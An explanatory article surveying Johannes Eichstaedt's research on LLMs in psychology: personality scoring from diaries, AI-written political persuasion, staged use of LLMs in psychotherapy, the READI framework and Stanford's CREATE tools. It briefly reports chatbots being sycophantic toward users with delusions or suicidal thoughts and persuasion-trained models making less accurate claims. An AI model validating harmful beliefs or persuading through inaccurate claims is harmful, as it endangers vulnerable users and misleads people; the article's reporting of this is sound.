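Even correct averages would not be enough, because psychologists also study how traits go together. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, a small study of one family of models using a short Italian questionnaire, found that the parts of the models' personality profiles were plausible but did not fit together as people's do. It recommends using LLMs to draft and try out questions, but not to replace people when validating a test.

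### Scoring people's personality from what they say

Eichstaedt has also worked on using LLMs to judge people. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models estimate people's Big Five traits from their own words. The study was published in Nature Human Behaviour in March 2026. Aidan Wright of the University of Michigan was the first author, and Eichstaedt was the fourth of seven.

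More than 160 people took part, in two samples, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. One group recorded whatever was passing through their minds. The other kept video diaries, spending about a minute each day describing the day's most significant event. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, later used the diaries to measure psychiatric symptoms. They had diaries from 108 people aged 18 to 40, who each made about 15 recordings averaging 120 words, or about 1,800 words per person.

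Wright's team gave the models the transcripts and asked them to answer personality questions as each speaker would. The models did this "zero-shot", without examples of other people's scores to learn from. The agreement between their scores and people's self-ratings still met or exceeded several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others. Averaging the models' scores gave the strongest agreement. The scores also predicted participants' daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis.

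Related studies give a rough idea of how strong such agreement is. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) found an average correlation of .29 between Big Five self-reports and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's estimates from Facebook posts. Ringwald and colleagues found .42 for psychiatric symptoms in the video diaries. Both correlations are in the same range as those for the earlier personality estimates from Facebook posts, so these estimates too are more useful for research on groups than for judging one person.

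The university's publicity went further than the study, suggesting that AI might understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends". In the same release, the university acknowledged that the researchers never compared the models with participants' friends or relatives, and the benchmarks came from elsewhere. The study also did not establish whether accuracy varies by age, gender or race, though Peters and Matz had found more accurate estimates for women and younger people on several traits.

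There is also conflicting evidence about the method. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* analysed a large sample of written answers and found that zero-shot models did worst, while models customised for the task agreed better with self-reports. Wright's samples were small, and the result may depend on the model and on what people talk about.

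A more basic problem is that the standard of accuracy was people's own ratings, which are also open to social desirability bias. A model could match them partly by reproducing that bias. The Mainz researchers found that chatbots rated human writers higher on openness and self-esteem than human raters did. If an error like this affects everyone equally, a correlation can't reveal it, because adding half a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. But it would matter to a psychologist comparing one person's score with a published norm.

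### AI-written political messages

Eichstaedt began working on persuasion before either of these studies, with Hui Bai, Jan Voelkel and the Stanford sociologist Robb Willer. They first posted their results in 2023. The journal version, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 with Bai as first author and Eichstaedt as fourth of five.

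The team ran three experiments with 4,829 participants in total and registered its plans in advance. Participants gave their views on a policy before and after reading a short text. Some read an argument written by a model of the GPT-3 generation, others read one by an ordinary person, and a control group read something neutral. The policies included an assault weapons ban, a carbon tax and paid parental leave, all of which divide Americans along party lines.

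The AI-written arguments shifted opinion more than the neutral text did, typically by a few points on a scale of 0 to 100. Arguments by human writers worked about as well. Participants tended to see the writers of the AI messages as more logical and better informed, and the human writers as more original and more inclined to tell stories. A shift of a few points will not turn an opponent of gun control into a supporter, but it could matter in a close vote if enough people read the message. The human writers were amateurs, so the experiments do not show that the models could match professional campaigners.

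Since then, research has moved from single messages to conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. Talking with a model changed people's views considerably more than reading a message it had written. Training models to persuade and instructing them to use plenty of facts and evidence increased the effect further. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Readers in the earlier experiments who found the AI's arguments more factual were responding to a style, and in newer systems that style can accompany more false claims.

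## What does he think AI can do in mental health care, and what is he building?

Eichstaedt thinks that LLMs may one day deliver some kinds of psychotherapy on their own. For now, he wants them to help therapists with small tasks and take on more only as the evidence allows. He and nine co-authors set out this position in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), published in npj Mental Health Research in April. Elizabeth Stade, the clinical psychologist in his lab, was the first author and Eichstaedt the last. The other co-authors included Lyle Ungar and H. Andrew Schwartz, from the World Well-Being Project, and Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a Stanford psychiatry professor who studies how clinics adopt new treatments.

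Their interest in LLMs, which can respond to whatever a patient writes, came partly from the failings of older mental health chatbots. Woebot, for example, followed fixed rules to choose from replies that people had written in advance. Chatbots of this kind often misunderstood unexpected answers, which is probably one reason so many users gave up on them.

### From assistant to therapist

Stade and her co-authors describe three stages, which they compare to the development of self-driving cars. An assistive LLM does limited, low-risk jobs, as automatic emergency braking briefly helps a driver. A collaborative LLM proposes much of the treatment, but a therapist checks and edits it, as a driver supervises adaptive cruise control. A fully autonomous LLM assesses the patient, chooses a treatment and delivers it without a therapist's oversight.

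In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), for example, patients do homework to practise between sessions, often by filling in worksheets about their thoughts. Therapists then have to make sense of fragmented records of what a patient did, as Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*. The table applies the three stages to homework.

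| Stage | What the LLM does with homework | What the therapist does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Summarises finished worksheets | Uses the summary in the next session | Supervising the tool takes extra time |
| Collaborative | Drafts the next assignment | Edits the draft before the patient sees it | A busy therapist approves it without proper checks |
| Fully autonomous | Sets and reviews homework as part of a whole treatment | Has no direct oversight | The LLM misses a suicide risk or gives harmful advice |

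In an example from the 2024 paper, an LLM helps a patient with a worksheet for testing the thought "I'm unlovable." Under evidence for the thought, she writes that she has always felt this way. The LLM reminds her that evidence means facts, ideally ones that would stand up in court, and asks what facts she has. She gets this narrow, useful correction while she is still working on the problem.

But this kind of help is hard to place in the table, because real-time feedback reaches the patient before a therapist can check it. The group's June 2024 policy brief, *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), still lists it among the assistive and collaborative uses, so the stage evidently depends on how narrow the task is as well as on who checks the output. Yet patients can type anything into a worksheet, including that they want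 to die, so even a homework helper needs a reliable way to notice this and alert someone.

### Why they want to start small

The main reason is that an LLM's mistakes in therapy could include mishandling a risk of suicide, which is far more serious than summarising a business meeting badly. Stade and colleagues also distinguish between imitating a therapist's technique and helping a patient with it. An LLM can easily suggest a more balanced thought, but CBT is supposed to work through open questions that lead a patient to re-examine a belief, and asking those is harder. They therefore expect highly structured treatments, such as CBT for insomnia, to be automated sooner than less structured ones.

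Some of their reasons are now out of date. In early 2024, LLMs could lose track of details from earlier in long conversations, such as a suicidal patient owning a gun, and most could not detect a patient fidgeting or rolling their eyes. The team expected that longer memory and the ability to process sound and video would fill some of these gaps, and the technology has since moved in that direction. Their doubts about judgement are harder to settle with a larger model. A therapist has to know when to challenge a patient, how to repair a damaged relationship and when to end treatment.

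The team wants evidence in a set order before LLMs take on larger roles in care. Developers should first show that a tool does no harm, or very little compared with its benefits, as in the earliest trials of a new drug. They should measure outcomes including suicidality, self-harm and risk to others. Researchers should then find out whether patients and therapists accept the tool and compare it directly with standard treatments. Developers could also expand a tool's role within one treatment. For example, once an LLM reliably collects sleep diaries from people with insomnia, they could extend it to a full insomnia assessment.

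The team would tolerate some errors, since human therapists make mistakes too, and suggests grading them by how serious they are. Getting the name of a patient's partner wrong would be tolerable, but missing a mention of suicidality would be "unacceptable". That last standard is hard to apply, because human therapists sometimes miss suicidality too, and no test can show that a tool never will. A regulator would need an acceptable rate of misses, which the paper doesn't give.

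The paper is clearer about what developers should not aim for. A company that trains an LLM to keep people using its app may get loyal users whose mental health is no better. Exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear, works well for anxiety, yet popular anxiety apps rarely include it. The team suspects that developers worry about putting users off or being sued if an exercise goes badly.

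Supervision could weaken if clinics respond to AI assistance by giving each therapist more patients. Therapists may stop checking the drafts properly, and the collaborative stage could then become automation in practice. They may also be left with the hardest cases and burn out. The team proposes research into how many cases one clinician can safely oversee.

Eichstaedt and his colleagues are still optimistic about the long run. If LLMs could screen, treat and follow up patients, researchers could run far larger trials and find out which parts of a therapy work. They could also test whether patients need a human relationship to get better.

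### What READI requires

In *Readiness Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)*, Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2025) present a framework of six criteria for judging whether a tool is ready for patients. They reviewed existing guidelines from medicine, mental health and AI, and found broad agreement on matters such as safety and privacy, but nothing that fully covered AI in mental health.

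| Criterion | What a tool should do |
|---|---|
| Safety | Help prevent dangerous behaviour and show no extreme or inflammatory traits itself |
| Privacy | Keep health information confidential and let patients see their own |
| Equity | Work equally well for all demographic groups and respect cultural differences |
| Engagement | Hold people's attention neither too much nor too little for their needs |
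| Effectiveness | Reduce symptoms and improve daily functioning and well-being |
| Implementation | Fit into clinics' routines and existing technology at a reasonable cost |

The policy brief gives the example of a chatbot for depression. The chatbot detects signs of suicidality and violence and protects medical data, so it may meet the criteria for safety and privacy. But nobody has shown that it works better than no treatment, so it doesn't meet the criterion for effectiveness. People also use it so much every day that it may be too engaging.

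READI is more useful as a list of questions than as a test. A July 2026 article, *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, credits it with looking beyond accuracy but criticizes it for giving developers no testing procedures or benchmarks to follow. That criticism is fair, because two hospitals could apply all six criteria to the same chatbot and reach opposite decisions. The brief itself uses two standards for effectiveness. Its depression example mentions beating no treatment, but its recommendations call for a comparison with standard treatments.

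### CREATE and its four tools

The team can apply these ideas at CREATE, a centre Stanford announced on 28 August 2025 with an $11.5 million grant from the National Institutes of Health. Eichstaedt and Wiltsey Stirman co-direct it. Nearly 7 per cent of people in the US have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to Stanford HAI's *New Center to Drive AI Innovation in PTSD Treatment* (2025). Effective therapies exist, but many patients cannot get them, especially in rural areas, and public clinics often can't afford to train their staff. CREATE's tools are meant to help with each of these problems.

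| Tool | Who uses it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| TherapyTrainer | Therapists learning a treatment | Practice with simulated patients, and feedback |
| COACH-AI | Therapists treating patients | Advice on particular cases and difficulties |
| Worksheet Helper | Patients | Support with homework between sessions |
| ImpleMentor | Clinic teams | Help with planning and introducing a new treatment |

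Only Worksheet Helper is for patients. With the others, the LLM's advice goes to a trained person rather than directly to the patient, as the staged approach recommends. CREATE's stated aims include evaluating its tools on the READI criteria. The research team includes people from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Penn, Dartmouth, New York University, Vanderbilt, Rush and the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio. Stanford Medicine lists three partner organisations: the VA's National Center for PTSD, the STRONG STAR Training Initiative and the Beck Community Initiative.

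TherapyTrainer is the furthest along. It teaches written exposure therapy, a short treatment in which patients write about a traumatic event under a therapist's guidance. The therapist holds five practice sessions by text message with a simulated patient, who is either a Latino combat veteran in his thirties or a middle-aged Black woman who has experienced sexual trauma and partner violence and has a substance-use disorder. An AI consultant reads the conversation and comments on how closely the therapist followed the method. The patient and the consultant both run on OpenAI's GPT models and use instructions that the team wrote with help from experts in the treatment.

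The tests so far have been small. Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues (*TherapyTrainer*, 2025) developed the prototype with four clinicians and experts, tried it with 14 therapists at a training workshop and then interviewed six therapists about its usability. The workshop group found it acceptable, and it may have helped them feel prepared. These tests could not measure whether therapists treated patients better after using it.

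Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025) reported that the AI consultant sometimes told therapists to teach distressed patients deep breathing. This plausible advice could have undermined written exposure therapy, in which patients learn that distress fades by itself if they don't try to avoid or suppress it. Stade thought the advice probably came from the model's broad training on internet text. Specialists caught the mistake while the patient was still simulated, which is the best practical argument in CREATE's work so far for the staged approach.

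The team's next step is a randomised trial comparing the AI consultant with a human one, including how the therapists' patients fare. Stade said it would be meaningful if the AI were "just as good". The trial will have to be fairly large to show that, because a small one could easily miss a real difference.

In June 2026, CREATE's *Publications* page had papers on TherapyTrainer but none devoted to the other three tools. There is still no published evidence that any CREATE tool improves patients' health. This is not surprising less than a year after the launch, but the centre's approach is still mostly a plan. Stanford Medicine lists future work with therapists and chatbot users on how a chatbot should respond to people at high risk of suicide while it directs them to more intensive care.

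### How many people already use chatbots for mental health

Many people haven't waited for clinical tools. Stade, Tait and colleagues, in *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, surveyed US adults, and 24 per cent said they used general-purpose LLMs for their mental health. Samuel Campione, Wiltsey Stirman and Eichstaedt were the other authors. (CREATE's own page for the survey mistakenly gives the citation for a different paper.)

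The 24 per cent should not be read as a national figure. The team matched its sample to the population by age, sex and race, but thought it probably contained too many early adopters of new technology. After a conservative adjustment, they estimated that 13 to 17 million US adults use LLMs in this way, which is about 5 or 6 per cent of adults, whereas 24 per cent would be more than 60 million. Use has probably grown since.

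Users were more likely than other participants to be young, male and Black, and their mental health was worse. They often had trouble getting ordinary treatment because of cost or insurance, and they liked that chatbots were free and always available. Some wanted emotional support, while others wanted to learn therapy skills or add to the therapy they already had.

These numbers are a problem for the staged approach. A careful developer can keep a clinical tool at the assistive stage for years, but someone who asks ChatGPT for help with panic attacks is already using an LLM with no therapist involved. For that person, the alternative may be no help at all. Eichstaedt's stages are a good guide for clinics deciding what to adopt, but they do little for people who never reach a clinic. Those people depend on how companies design general-purpose chatbots.

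### What he has said in public, and what the evidence supports

Eichstaedt described one danger of such chatbots in a June 2025 Al Jazeera article, *How generative AI is affecting people’s minds*. Some users of an online forum had come to believe that AI was god-like or was making them god-like. He thought this looked like people with delusional tendencies, of the kind seen in mania or schizophrenia, talking to models that are "a little too sycophantic". Such a model may confirm a strange belief that a friend might question. He was describing how chatbots can worsen an existing illness, and did not claim that they make healthy people psychotic.

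Danish researchers later found that using chatbots may worsen delusions and mania in people with mental illness, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*. This supports the demand that developers test for harm first. It also suggests that they should test on people with serious mental illness, since a chatbot that is safe for someone with mild anxiety could still be dangerous for someone with mania.

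At CREATE's launch in August 2025, Eichstaedt said that LLMs "are not ready to act as stand-alone therapists" but had a lot of potential to support people who provide care. The best evidence against this caution comes from a randomised trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth. They tested Therabot, a generative chatbot (Hughes, 2026, *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care*), on adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) reports that those who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list.

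The trial shows that a chatbot built for therapy can help people, which was still uncertain when Eichstaedt and his colleagues published their proposal. It does not show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist, because the people on the waiting list received no comparable treatment. Researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, so Therabot was not working entirely on its own. Under the staged approach, a sensible next step would be to test it against standard therapy, and to reduce monitoring only if the safety results justify it. But for patients who would otherwise wait months, better results than a waiting list already matter, and they are a reason to move through the stages faster.

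Another study scored a chatbot's therapy sessions on the same scale researchers use for human therapists. Dolan (2026) reported in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot was strong on empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to the person it was talking to. Stade's team had described a similar gap between imitating techniques and using them well two years earlier. Patients may therefore be poor judges of a chatbot, since they are likely to notice warmth more readily than a badly chosen exercise.

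The 2024 proposal also raised the longer-term question of whether relying on chatbots might change people's relationships or social skills. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some turned to other people for help when they couldn't use it. A study of AI companions from the Stanford lab led by Diyi Yang, a co-author of the deactivation paper, found lower well-being among users who had few social ties and sought emotional support from the companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

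Neither study tested a therapy tool, and the effect of giving up AI was small. Still, the studies suggest that Worksheet Helper could replace some conversations with other people, even if its advice is good. A patient who gets stuck on a worksheet might otherwise ask a partner or bring the problem to the next session. CREATE could measure whether patients have fewer of these conversations when they use the tool.

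Eichstaedt's position seems to have changed little since 2024, although his emphasis may be shifting. His lab's recent work on when LLMs can safely deliver psychotherapy goes beyond helping therapists, but it fits a plan that always included autonomous therapy as a possible last stage.

### Commercial interests

Eichstaedt also has a commercial interest in this field. In the 2024 PNAS Nexus paper on social desirability bias, he and Ungar disclosed that they consult for a start-up that uses LLMs in mental health care. His recommendations could affect such companies. For example, if health systems required therapists to supervise AI tools, companies that sell tools to therapists would gain an advantage over those that sell stand-alone chatbots.

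His financial interest is a reason to read his advice with some care, but not to dismiss it. Much of what he and his colleagues ask for, including trials against standard treatments and systematic records of harm, would cost any company money. They also warn against training clinical LLMs on outcomes tied to a company's profit, such as the time people spend in an app. The interest would matter more if he evaluated a product made by a company that pays him, or helped to set the benchmarks that READI still lacks.
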